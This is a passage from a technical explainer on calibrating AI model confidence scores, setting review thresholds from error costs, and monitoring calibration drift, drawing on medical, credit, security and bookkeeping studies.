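| Rating, 3–5 levels | 89 | 67% | 58% | 0.137 | 0.116 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 84% | 96% | 0.154 | 0.068 |
| Mean of the four groups | | | | 0.143 | 0.073 |

Across all items, ECE was 0.073, about half the mean ECE of the four groups. The model was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on the largest group, so the errors partly cancelled when the groups were pooled. Comparing the pooled ECE with the mean somewhat overstates the error that pooling hides, because the mean counts all four groups equally and the two smallest have ECEs within their chance floors. The average weighted by number of items is about 0.107, still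 well above 0.073.

Khan and Misri first fitted one temperature to everything. The result, 2.43, was a compromise between the twelve-option group, which needed 4.20, and the largest group, which needed 0.75. It flattened the scores of 681 answers that were already too low, and pooled ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.173. One temperature for each group reduced the mean ECE to 0.073. (That this equals the original pooled figure is a coincidence.)

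An earlier calibration contributed to the problem. Laya comes with a stored temperature for each group, and the value for questions with many options is 0.1006, which would make a near coin flip look almost certain. The software replaces that extreme value with 0.5, but this still sharpens scores that should be flattened. The new fit implies a value of about 2.1. Laya also returns two numbers that a developer could mistake for the probability of being right. The "confidence" field measures how concentrated the probabilities are, and on the choice and rating questions it averaged 47% when accuracy was 69%.

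To avoid testing a correction on the answers used to fit it, Khan and Misri divided the items into five parts, fitted the temperatures on four and applied them to the fifth, then repeated this for each part. This still left similar items in both the fitting and test data. In a harder test, they fitted the temperatures on six of the seven sets and applied them to the seventh. The mean ECE was then 0.099, so the improvement shrank by more than a third. Calibration got worse on two of the seven sets, the multilingual messages and the urgency ratings.

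The researchers repeated both tests on 33 versions of the model, most of which they had trained on similar data. Separate temperatures helped 31 versions when the items were mixed, but only 21 when a whole set was held out. The second figure is probably the better guide to what a firm would see on new work.

The groups were also too coarse. Within the largest one, Laya was underconfident by 22 points on Japanese messages and overconfident by 15 on Arabic ones. A single temperature for both languages can't correct either error. A firm could add languages to its list of groups, as multicalibration does, but each additional group needs its own labels.

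### How many labels each method needs

Khan and Misri limited the number of labelled items per group and measured calibration on the rest. The last column of the table shows roughly how many labels each method needed to cut the mean ECE from 0.143 to below 0.093.

| Method | Input for each past answer | Numbers to fit | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Probability of every option, and the right option | 1 | 10 |
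| Platt scaling | Score and verdict | 2 | 20 |
| Histogram binning | Score and verdict | 1 per bin | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | Score and verdict | Depends on the data | 80 |

Temperature scaling came close to its best performance with only 10 labels. Platt scaling overtook it at about 40 labels, and with 320 it reached a mean ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. Platt scaling's extra parameter lets it fit the errors more closely but takes more data to set correctly. Khan and Misri also cite CalArena, a benchmark of about 2,000 experiments on tables and images, in which smooth curves beat methods based on bins.

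A flexible method can appear perfectly calibrated on the answers used to fit it. Histogram binning and isotonic regression both had an ECE of 0.000 on those answers, but 0.059 and 0.108 in the first test on other answers. In the group of 25 yes-or-no questions, isotonic regression gave every answer a new score of exactly 0 or 1, because it was fitted to small runs of answers that were all correct or all incorrect. Anyone applying a threshold to these scores would treat every answer scored 1 as certain. Limiting the new scores to a range such as 0.02 to 0.98 prevents the most extreme overconfidence.

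Ten labels may be enough to fit a temperature, T, but not to check whether the correction worked. For the 25 yes-or-no questions, the plausible values of T ran from 0.20 to 0.88. A raw score of 70% becomes 99% at T = 0.20 and 72% at T = 0.88. The figure of 10 is also an average over many random samples, and a firm has only one sample. It will need hundreds more answers to measure the corrected scores to within a few percentage points.

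The numbers in the table also come from one small model and unusually tidy data. A language model wrote every item to fit a chosen label, then labelled it again without seeing that label, and Khan and Misri dropped the items where the two labels differed. "Right" here means agreement with the model that wrote the items. Real tickets are messier and their labels less consistent, so a firm will probably need more than the table shows.

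With enough labeled examples, a firm might do better to train another model than to recalibrate Laya. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on the study's 2,818 training items, was right on 88% of the twelve-option support questions, compared with 73% for Laya. Recalibrating Laya would make its confidence scores more reliable but wouldn't raise its accuracy.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

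Suppose a review costs R, an error that gets through costs L, and a reviewer catches every error. If the firm uses an answer without review, and the answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. Review costs R whatever the answer. Skipping review is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)L < R, or p > 1 − R/L.

| Cost of an error | Skip review above |
|---|---|
| 2 reviews | 50% |
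| 5 reviews | 80% |
| 10 reviews | 90% |
| 50 reviews | 98% |

If an error costs no more than a review, reviewing is never worthwhile. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors, a review prevents less damage, and the threshold falls to 1 − R/(dL). With L = 5R and reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the threshold is 75% instead of 80%.

Each domain gets its own threshold because errors are more expensive in some domains than in others. A support ticket sent to the wrong team may cost a firm as much as five reviews, while a missed contract clause may cost as much as fifty, or far more. A firm that uses a 90% threshold for both will waste effort reviewing tickets and accept too much risk on contracts.

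But p has to be the real probability, and a raw score may be far from it. Laya gave 184 of the twelve-option questions a score of at least 0.99, but 82% of those answers were right. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the rule sets the threshold at 98%, so the firm would accept all 184 answers without review. Errors would then cost it an average of 0.18 × 50, or about nine times the cost of a review, per answer.

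Khan and Misri ran a cost test in which a review cost a tenth as much as an error. They used labelled data to choose the single threshold on the raw scores that minimised cost, but it still cost 0.103 of an error per item. Sending every item to a reviewer would have cost less, at 0.100. After recalibration, the cost was 0.090.

Scores that are too low can be just as harmful. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested six decision models, including Jev and two versions of Laya, on items generated by explicit rules that determined the right answers. One task was to flag phishing emails, with a missed attack counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging an email with probability p of being an attack is then worthwhile if 20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 (about 4.8%). Jev was good at telling attacks from ordinary mail, but it was underconfident and gave nearly all the legitimate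 emails more than a 4.8% chance of being an attack. Applying the threshold to its scores therefore flagged 498 of the 500 emails, about half of which were legitimate.

In another task, the models chose a priority for support tickets, and the penalty for setting it a level too low was twice the penalty for setting it a level too high. Taking Jev's most likely answer led to a penalty of 1,080 units per 10,000 tickets. Choosing the answer with the lowest expected penalty, according to Jev's probabilities, raised this to 2,300. For a weaker model, Kev-4B, the same rule reduced the penalty from 8,980 to 5,000. The tickets came from only 15 templates, so the exact amounts mean little outside the test. Still, choosing by expected penalty can turn a harmless-looking calibration error into a worse decision, even when the model's most likely answers are good.

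### How much work passes at a target error

Many firms can't estimate what an error costs them, so they set a limit instead, such as at most 10% wrong among the answers they use without review. They then use labelled data to find the lowest confidence threshold that meets the limit. Khan and Misri tried three ways of doing this. Each cell shows coverage (the share of items that passed the threshold), followed by the share of passing items that were wrong.

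| Target error | One threshold, raw scores | One threshold, recalibrated scores | A threshold for each group, raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0%, 11.8% wrong | 26.0%, 6.0% wrong | 31.0%, 6.1% wrong |
| 10% | 6.9%, 13.0% wrong | 46.3%, 10.5% wrong | 45.4%, 10.3% wrong |
| 20% | 72.1%, 20.1% wrong | 73.5%, 20.3% wrong | 70.9%, 19.9% wrong |

At the 10% target, recalibration raised coverage from 6.9% to 46.3%. With raw scores, the overconfident twelve-option answers filled the top of the scale. The threshold had to be high enough to exclude most of their errors, which meant it also excluded nearly every answer in the other groups.

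Separate thresholds on the raw scores did almost as well as recalibration, so most of the gain came from treating the groups separately. A firm that needs only a pass-or-review decision can therefore set a threshold for each group without recalibrating the scores. Recalibrated scores are more useful when costs change. If an error becomes twice as expensive, a firm can calculate the new threshold from the formula, whereas with raw scores it has to use its labelled answers again to find new thresholds.

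With a target error rate of 20%, the three approaches look equally good overall. But the answers accepted under the single raw threshold had an error rate of 27% in the twelve-option group, about a third above the target, and 16% in the largest group.

None of the three approaches reliably met the 10% target. Khan and Misri repeated the test with the data split ten different ways, and the error rate with recalibrated scores exceeded 10% every time, though usually not by much. Some excess is predictable, because the lowest threshold that passes on one sample often passes partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new answers.

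A firm can guard against this by testing its chosen threshold on a separate sample. If 400 new answers above the threshold contain at most 28 errors (7%), the true error rate is very probably below 10%, because a rate of 10% would produce so few errors only about 3% of the time. This lowers coverage, since the firm has to aim for an error rate of about 7% to be confident that the true rate is below 10%.

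Coverage also depends on whether the firm counts fields or whole invoices. Even if 90% of invoice fields pass, most invoices may contain at least one that doesn't, so a person still has to open them. Sharma and colleagues found the same problem when they sent Laya's least confident answers to Jev. On the phishing emails, passing on a third of the answers closed half the accuracy gap between the two models. But each email came with several questions, and almost every email had at least one doubtful answer, so it still needed a call to Jev.

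A better threshold can't make up for scores that separate positive and negative cases poorly. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) compared a fixed threshold of 0.5 with thresholds tuned for each question on 1,000 labelled examples. It measured F1, which combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of items needing a flag that got one. For attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, raising the threshold to 0.85 improved F1 from 0.717 to 0.833. For void contract clauses, 0.5 was already the best threshold, and performance stayed poor because the scores didn't separate void clauses from valid ones well enough (AUROC 0.784).

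### Corrections that fail in another domain

A threshold that works on one set of questions may be wrong for another, even with the same model. Jev has now been tested enough to show how much its calibration varies.

- *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) found Jev almost perfectly calibrated at the top of the scale. Its 877 answers with a score of at least 0.90 had a mean score of 98.2% and were right 98.3% of the time.
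- *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found it overconfident on every benchmark, by 6 to 14 points. On one of them, which uses questions about research abstracts, Jev and two other models were right on only 86% to 88% of the answers that passed a threshold of 0.9.
- In *TypedBench*, Jev was underconfident on every question about tickets and phishing, but overconfident when asked what the writer of a possibly harmful request intended.

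With a threshold of 0.9, about 2% of the answers accepted from Jev were wrong on one set of medical questions, and at least 12% were wrong on another. The threshold also doesn't transfer to other models. On the first set, the error rate above 0.9 ranged from 1.7% for Jev to 12.8% for the worst of the 13 decision models. Sharma and colleagues conclude that operators should correct each question separately for each model.

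In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a correction transfers. Their decision model was already well calibrated on three sets of medical questions. They fitted a temperature on MedQA, a set of exam questions, and applied it to other sets. ECE stayed about the same on a set of published cases (0.063 before, 0.061 after), but rose from 0.028 to 0.038 on a similar set of exam questions and from 0.071 to 0.112 on DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult case reports. All these questions are medical, so "medicine" would have been too broad a domain.

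Khan and Misri cite a similar failure from a 2026 preprint by Teke on a Turkish decision model. Temperature scaling improved calibration on the development data but raised smooth ECE from 0.027 to 0.045 on held-out support questions. In both cases the scores were already fairly well calibrated, so correcting them could help only a little and could easily do harm. A firm should first check whether a domain's ECE exceeds its chance floor, and leave the scores alone if it doesn't.

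Labels from the target domain can correct large calibration errors. Lee and colleagues also asked their model for the probability that a patient would die in hospital, using records from the first 24 hours after admission. It ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its average estimate was 31% when only 2.6% of the patients died. The model had no information about how common death was at that hospital. Platt scaling on local records reduced ECE from 0.286 to 0.007, and using only 50 labelled patients still reduced it to about 0.03.

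That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a random sample of 50 patients would contain about one death on average, and often none. Such a sample shows that death is rare, which is enough to remove most of the ECE, but it provides almost no evidence on whether a patient with a corrected score of 20% has a 20% chance of dying. When one outcome is rare, the firm should count the examples of that outcome in the sample, not the total number of labels.

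Pooled results can also hide poor calibration in a small domain. In *MedJev*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an unrelated model of the same name that reads medical images. Its accuracy was 62% on all 36,286 test cases and 93% on the 14% where it was most confident, and its ECE was 0.062. But 92% of the cases came from one benchmark of figures from research papers. If the scores had been off by 20 points on the other 8%, which were skin lesions, chest X-rays and other clinical cases, ECE would have risen by less than 0.02.

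### A domain with too few labels

When a domain has only a handful of labelled answers, the safest course is to send all its answers to review, and the software should do this by default. Khan and Misri's code accepts no answers from a group without its own threshold, and it keeps the raw scores for a group with fewer than ten labelled items. Reviewing everything takes a lot of work, but each review also produces a label, so a busy domain won't need full review for long.

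The cost rule indicates when the firm can stop. If an error costs as much as five reviews, the firm needs good evidence that the answers it plans to accept are right more than 80% of the time. Suppose 37 of the first 40 are right. A system with 80% accuracy would do that well only about 3% of the time, so the firm can reasonably start skipping reviews at that score. If an error costs as much as fifty reviews, the required accuracy is 98%, and 40 right answers out of 40 would be weak evidence. The firm would need about 150 right answers in a row for similar assurance. A domain where errors are expensive therefore needs more labels as well as a higher threshold.

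The DiagnosisArena result shows the risk of borrowing a correction from a neighbouring domain. A common compromise is to combine results from both domains, giving the domain's own results more weight as they accumulate. Suppose a firm has 20 labelled family-law answers scored 0.9, of which 12 were right, and other legal answers with that score are right 80% of the time. It could count the wider legal record as 20 extra answers, 16 of them right. The combined estimate is 28 out of 40, or 70%. After 200 family-law answers at the same 60% accuracy, the estimate would be about 62%. The number 20 reflects a judgment about how similar the two domains are, and the firm should test it on domains that already have plenty of labels.

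With 10 to 40 labels, temperature scaling is the best of the four methods if the model supplies a probability for every option, and Platt scaling is the natural choice if it doesn't. Either can make the scores more useful for deciding which answers to review first, but skipping review isn't justified until enough answers above the threshold have turned out right.

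## What long records of outcomes show

A correction that works this month may be wrong next year, and only a long record of outcomes can show how long it keeps working. Weather forecasters have the best such record. US forecasters have given the public a probability of rain since 1965. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared more than 17,000 of these forecasts from four years in Chicago with the weather that followed. At nearly every probability, rain fell about as often as predicted.

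These ordinary forecasters, doing their regular jobs, were better calibrated than most volunteers in psychologists' experiments, who were overconfident. The forecasters' working conditions probably explain much of the difference, and an AI product has only some of those conditions.

| Condition | Rain forecasts | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Quick outcomes | Within a day or two | Seconds for code with tests, years for some legal advice |
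| Clear outcomes | The gauge either collects rain or doesn't | Experts may disagree |
| Complete outcomes | Every forecast gets one | Often only the answers that somebody checks |
| Repetition | The same question every day | Many questions, but users and tasks change |
| Routine scoring | Part of the job | Only if the operator sets it up |
| No effect on the outcome | Forecasts don't change the weather | Scores affect what people do next |

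An AI product has a clear advantage in volume, since it can give more answers in a day than the Chicago forecasters gave in four years. A system that reads invoices works in conditions fairly similar to the forecasters', because the same fields recur and an accountant can check most of them in a minute. The conditions are much less similar for an assistant that gives legal advice.

### Hospital models that drifted

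Hospitals also keep long records, but theirs are less encouraging. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases in which models kept ranking patients about as well as before while their predicted probabilities became less accurate.

Davis and colleagues built models to predict acute kidney injury using data from patients admitted to US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. They used several methods, including logistic regression and neural networks. Every model increasingly overestimated the risk, although AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Patients also became older, took more medicines, and more often had a history of cancer or diabetes.

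The second case is EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. The data cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted ÷ observed | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Predicted risk rose partly because the patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. But deaths fell, probably because surgery and anaesthesia had improved, which the model's predictions couldn't reflect. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed the growing gap between predicted and actual deaths.

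Correcting the scores once would not have been enough. At the start, multiplying every predicted risk by 4.1/5.6 would have made the average right. By the end, the same correction would have given an average of about 5.6%, twice the observed rate. Some developers therefore update their models on a schedule. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* gives the example of QRISK, a heart disease risk model that its developers now update every year.

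Van Calster and colleagues also point out that acting on a model's predictions can make them wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of some event, and doctors respond with a treatment that prevents half of the expected events. Only 100 patients then have the event instead of 200, and the score looks 10 points too high. If the hospital lowers the score to 10%, doctors may stop giving the treatment, and the risk will return to 20%. An AI operator can avoid the simplest form of this problem by recording whether each answer was right before anyone corrected it. If a reviewer fixes a contract summary and the operator logs it as right, the score will look better than it was.

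### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also be wrong from the day a hospital installs it. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled later studies and found 0.65. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to the same review. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that the model was also poorly calibrated.

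*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the usual settings, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, these figures imply that the model flags about 19% of all patients.

Much of the gap between Epic's results and the hospital's came from how each defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, whereas the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the model's measured accuracy could partly reflect the doctor's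 judgment.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that each hospital system can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the locally adjusted model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The table shows the score, from 0 to 100, at which each site would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

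| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed | AUROC | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The new version is clearly better, but each site still needs its own threshold and outcome data. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

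The result also depends on what counts as one prediction, because the model updates its score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 for whole hospitalizations and 0.62 for individual predictions. The share of alerts that were right was 14.5% by hospitalization but only about 4% by prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. For a nurse who responds to every alert, the share that are right is much closer to 4%. The same choice applies to an agent that updates its chance of success after every step, so its operator should decide, before looking at the results, which of those scores to check.

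### AI systems that forecast events

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests language models much as weather forecasters are tested, by scoring their predictions once the outcomes are known. The events haven't happened yet when the models answer, so the models can't have seen the outcomes in training. Forecasting tournaments that admit AI systems have the same advantage.

In ForecastBench results from October 2025, the best language model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, did better, at 0.081. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these figures are weak evidence about the gap today.

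A Brier score also combines calibration with discrimination, so anyone who uses the probabilities needs a reliability diagram as well as a leaderboard ranking.

An AI forecasting system has a shorter record than the weather forecasters, even if its score is good. A question about next year's inflation takes a year to resolve, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model. Many questions may also depend on one event, such as an election, so their outcomes aren't independent.

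### What the record should contain

An operator who wants a useful record has to decide what to save before the system gives its first answer, because some of the data can't be recovered later.

| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The answer, exactly as given | The verdict applies to this text, not to a corrected version |
| Raw score | New corrections start from it |
| Adjusted score | Shows whether the current correction works |
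| Model, prompt and correction versions | A change to any of them can change calibration |
| Domain | Each domain may need its own correction and threshold |
| Verifier and its version | A stricter verifier lowers measured accuracy |
| Verdict | Right, wrong or undecided |
| Dates of the answer and the verdict | Show how old the evidence is and how long verdicts take |
| Reason for review | Separates random checks from low scores and complaints |

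People are most likely to leave the raw score out of the log, because users see only the adjusted one. Suppose the firm lowers raw scores of 0.9 to 0.8 starting in January and, after more errors, to 0.7 starting in June. If it saved only adjusted scores, an answer logged at 0.7 could have had a raw score of 0.9, or a raw score of 0.7 that needed no correction. The firm could no longer combine the two periods to fit a better adjustment rule.

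The verifier's version matters because a change of verifier can be mistaken for a problem with the model. Going by METR's results, a firm that switched from running tests to having maintainers review outputs could see its measured accuracy halve, even though the model hadn't changed.

Jarmak recommends tying each verdict to one version of the work, one version of the verifier and the environment in which the check ran. If an agent repairs a program after a failed test, the repaired program is a new item that needs its own verdict. When a later outcome contradicts a verdict, as when a vendor disputes an invoice that an accountant had approved, the operator should add the new verdict and keep the old one, because records of both show how often accountants miss errors.

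The log needs to include answers that nobody reviewed. Without them, the firm can't tell whether its verdicts cover 2% of its output or 60%, or whether the reviewed answers resemble the rest. It also needs to record why each answer was reviewed, because answers reviewed for their low scores will have more errors than a random sample.

### How far back to look

The usual way to keep a correction up to date is to refit it regularly on a sliding window of the most recent outcomes. A longer window contains more outcomes at each score, but more of them are out of date, so the correction follows changes more slowly.

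Suppose a firm receives 100 verdicts a month on answers scored near 80%, and their true accuracy falls by one point a month. The average outcome in a window is half as old as the window is long, so a six-month window gives the accuracy of three months ago, 3 points above the current accuracy. The table compares this lag with the standard error, which is the typical error from chance and about half of the 95% margin. The last column combines the two as the square root of the sum of their squares.

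| Window | Outcomes near 80% | Error from lag | Typical error from chance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 0.5 points | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 3 months | 300 | 1.5 points | 2.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 6 months | 600 | 3.0 points | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 12 months | 1,200 | 6.0 points | 1.2 points | 6.1 points |

The best of these is three months. In general, the length with the lowest combined error is

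w = ∛(2a(1 − a) ÷ (n × d²)),

where a is accuracy, n is the number of outcomes a month and d is the monthly change in accuracy. Here it gives 3.2 months. If accuracy changed by only a tenth of a point a month, the best window would be about 15 months. If the firm had 1,000 outcomes a month instead of 100, it would be about six weeks. A firm rarely knows d in advance, but it can try several lengths on its past data, fitting each window and testing it on the month that followed.

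Slow verdicts make the problem worse. If each verdict takes two months to arrive, the three-month window's lag grows from 1.5 to 3.5 points and its combined error to 4.2. Lenders have this problem because a borrower may take months or years to default. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found that credit-risk models had an ECE of 0.071 to 0.081 on loans from a later period. Recalibration on that period's own outcomes lowered it to between 0.005 and 0.029, so most of the error was correctable in principle. But a lender wouldn't have those outcomes in time, so the study uses this recalibration only as a diagnosis.

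Sliding windows have worked in practice when conditions changed fast. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* predicted whether patients admitted with COVID-19 in New York City would survive for 28 days. Treatments and survival changed rapidly in the first wave, and the original models lost calibration. The researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward by 500 patients at a time, and updated a model when its miscalibration passed a set limit. For all three types of model they tried, the updated versions always did better than the originals.

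Even 2,000 patients may include few at any one score. If a tenth of them had predictions near 80%, the window would hold 200 relevant outcomes, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. A firm can get more from a short window by fitting one smooth curve to all the scores. In Platt scaling, for example, b moves all the scores up or down, and a stretches or compresses them. The firm could refit b every month and a once a year. This works well if most of the change affects all scores in the same direction, as it did with EuroSCORE.

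### Changes that refitting can't correct

Refitting assumes that recent outcomes resemble the next ones and that the score still separates right answers from wrong ones. Two experiments from 2026 show what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, tested small models that estimate the probability that network traffic is part of an attack. His main result is that expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.40 under drift, whichever method he used. The two figures appear to come from different data sets. In the second, models trained on traffic from Monday to Thursday had an ECE of 0.39 to 0.45 on Friday's traffic. When he split the same data at random instead of by day, ECE was at most 0.001, so the rise from 0.04 to 0.40 probably understates the effect of drift.

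The change was also sudden. Friday's traffic included port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for ways in, but the training data contained none. Santillana divided Friday into two windows and tried to correct the scores in each.

- The first window contained floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server. A correction fitted on earlier data lowered the Brier score from 0.125 to 0.056.
- The second contained the port scans. A correction fitted on outcomes from the first window lowered the Brier score only from 0.539 to 0.504. Giving every event the same 55.5% probability, the true share of attacks, would have scored 0.247.

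Nobody would have known that share in time. Statistical methods that estimate it without new verdicts gave estimates of 4% or less. The AUROC in the second window was 0.56, so the scores contained almost no information that a correction could use.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) studBied a system that predicts how people will rate films. Its confidence depends on how many ratings it has for the person and the film. The study divided 20,000 later ratings into four blocks and used each block to adjust the next block's confidence threshold, below which predictions are removed. With the least confident 15% of predictions removed, the typical error on the rest was 1.032 rating points with the adjusted threshold and 1.028 with a fixed one.

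In the last three blocks, the two methods were within 0.001 of each other, so the adjustment made practically no difference. Doku concludes that it made things slightly worse, but that result comes entirely from the first block, when there was no earlier block to learn from.

Doku's explanation is still convincing. A count of past ratings can identify people for whom the system has little data, but not people whose tastes have changed. Removing the 25% of predictions with the lowest counts raised the error on the rest from 1.027 to 1.035, while removing the 25% on which five versions of the model disagreed most lowered it from 1.024 to 1.001. The firm in this position needs a source of confidence other than rating counts. He acknowledges that the evidence comes mainly from one collection of ratings.

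These results suggest that if calibration has worsened but AUROC on recent outcomes is steady, as with the hospital models, refitting will probably help. If AUROC has also fallen, the firm should send that domain's answers to review while it looks for the cause.

### Setting an alarm

A firm also needs to detect changes in accuracy between scheduled refits. Suppose it checks 15 combinations of score and domain every week and raises an alarm whenever accuracy falls outside the 95% margin. If nothing has changed, it will get about 39 false alarms a year. Widening the margin to three standard errors reduces that to about two.

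The stricter limit is slower to detect small changes. With 100 outcomes a week near 80%, accuracy has to move by 12 points before the alarm goes off, so the weekly check can mainly catch sudden failures. To catch gradual drift, the firm can also check the last 12 weeks together, which can detect a lasting change of about 3.5 points.

Each domain should have its own alarm, because a single alarm for all domains could easily miss a failure in a small one. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of surgical risk models over ten years, describes current practice as maintaining one common model for the entire patient population.

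Changes in the questions or the scores can provide an earlier warning because the firm doesn't have to wait for verdicts, but they are less reliable. *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026) examined weekly predictions of which students would stop taking part in online courses. The scores shifted most in July and December 2017, perhaps because of the academic calendar. Thresholds based on recent weeks, which may adapt to a holiday just as it ends, did no better overall than fixed ones.

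Scores can also look normal when the model is badly wrong. In one test, Santillana left port scans out of the training data and then ran the model on them. It classed nearly all of them as ordinary traffic, typically with a probability close to 100%, so a low-confidence alarm would not have gone off. Random checks of confident answers are the best protection against this.

### Replacing the model

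A new model needs a new correction, even if it is an improved version of the old one. After Santillana continued training his model on labelled traffic from the first Friday window, its AUROC on the port scans rose from 0.56 to 0.84, but its calibration error stayed at about 0.55. Khan and Misri found that the original Laya model stores a temperature for each type of question, but that none of their 30 retrained versions did. Software that relies on those temperatures could keep running without the right correction.

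The old record is still useful, because it contains real questions, many with known right answers. A firm can use it to prepare for the change:

1. Run the new model on a random sample of logged questions from each domain, using the prompt it will have in the product.
2. Reuse a verdict only where the new answer means the same as the old one. If 850 of 1,000 answers match, 150 need a new verdict, though the known right answer will settle many of those.
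3. Fit new corrections and thresholds, and keep some of the questions back to test them.
4. Run the new model silently beside the old one on current work, and compare both with the outcomes.
5. Switch one domain at a time, with extra random checks at first.

The fourth step matters because the new model may have seen some of the old questions in training, and because current questions may differ from the old ones. When the four health systems changed to Epic's second sepsis model, they kept calculating the first model's scores in the background, so the two could be compared on the same patients. An AI operator can make the same kind of comparison before the switch, while people still rely on the old model.

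Replacing a model partly restarts the record. If a firm changes models every four months and receives 100 verdicts a month on outputs scored near 80%, each model will have at most about 400 outcomes at that score, for a margin of error of about 4 points. To reduce that margin, the firm can collect more verdicts, keep a model longer, or use the old model's results as a starting estimate and give them less weight as new outcomes arrive.

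## Human reviewers: what their corrections teach and what the score does to them

Many of the verdicts in an outcome record come from human reviewers, who confirm or correct a model's answers. The firm can use both kinds of verdict to adjust future scores. But reviewers miss errors, they usually see only some of the answers, and the score on the screen can affect their judgment.

### Half a million bookkeeping reviews

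*Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) analysed six months of reviews on an AI-assisted accounting platform. For each financial transaction, a model predicts several fields, such as the vendor and the account it belongs to, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects the prediction. The data cover 541,621 reviews by 483 people for 1,184 client businesses. The reviewers confirmed 71% of the predictions and corrected the rest.

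The model already gave each prediction a confidence score. Sinha and Pandey trained a separate estimator, with isotonic regression as its last step, to predict whether a reviewer would confirm the prediction. Its inputs included:

- the model's own score
- how often reviewers had confirmed earlier predictions for the same vendor, category and business
- how unusual the amount was for that vendor

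They tested it on businesses left out of the training data. Its ECE was 0.037 and its AUROC was 0.845, compared with 0.662 for the model's own score. Recalibrating the model's score alone fixed its calibration but raised its AUROC only to 0.672, so the improvement in ranking came from the added information.

Past reviews would help because they show where the model is often wrong. Suppose the model gives 90% to its predictions for two payments, one to an electricity supplier and one to a large online shop. The first is almost certainly for utilities, while the second could be for stock, office supplies or a computer. Reviewers will have corrected many more predictions for the shop, so the estimator can give the second payment a lower score. The estimator may do even better with existing clients than it did in the test, where it had no history for any of the businesses.

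Sinha and Pandey then used each score to choose the 20% of transactions that reviewers should see. The table converts their percentages into counts per 1,000 transactions.

| | Estimator | Model's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to reviewers | 200 | 200 |
| Needing correction among these | 185 | 166 |
| Released without review | 800 | 800 |
| Needing correction among these | 76 | 95 |

With the estimator, 92.5% of the transactions sent to reviewers needed correction, so reviewers would spend little time on correct ones. But 9.5% of released transactions would be wrong, compared with 11.8% using the model's own score. A firm that can tolerate errors in at most 2% of released transactions couldn't use either score this way.

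### Problems with the bookkeeping evidence

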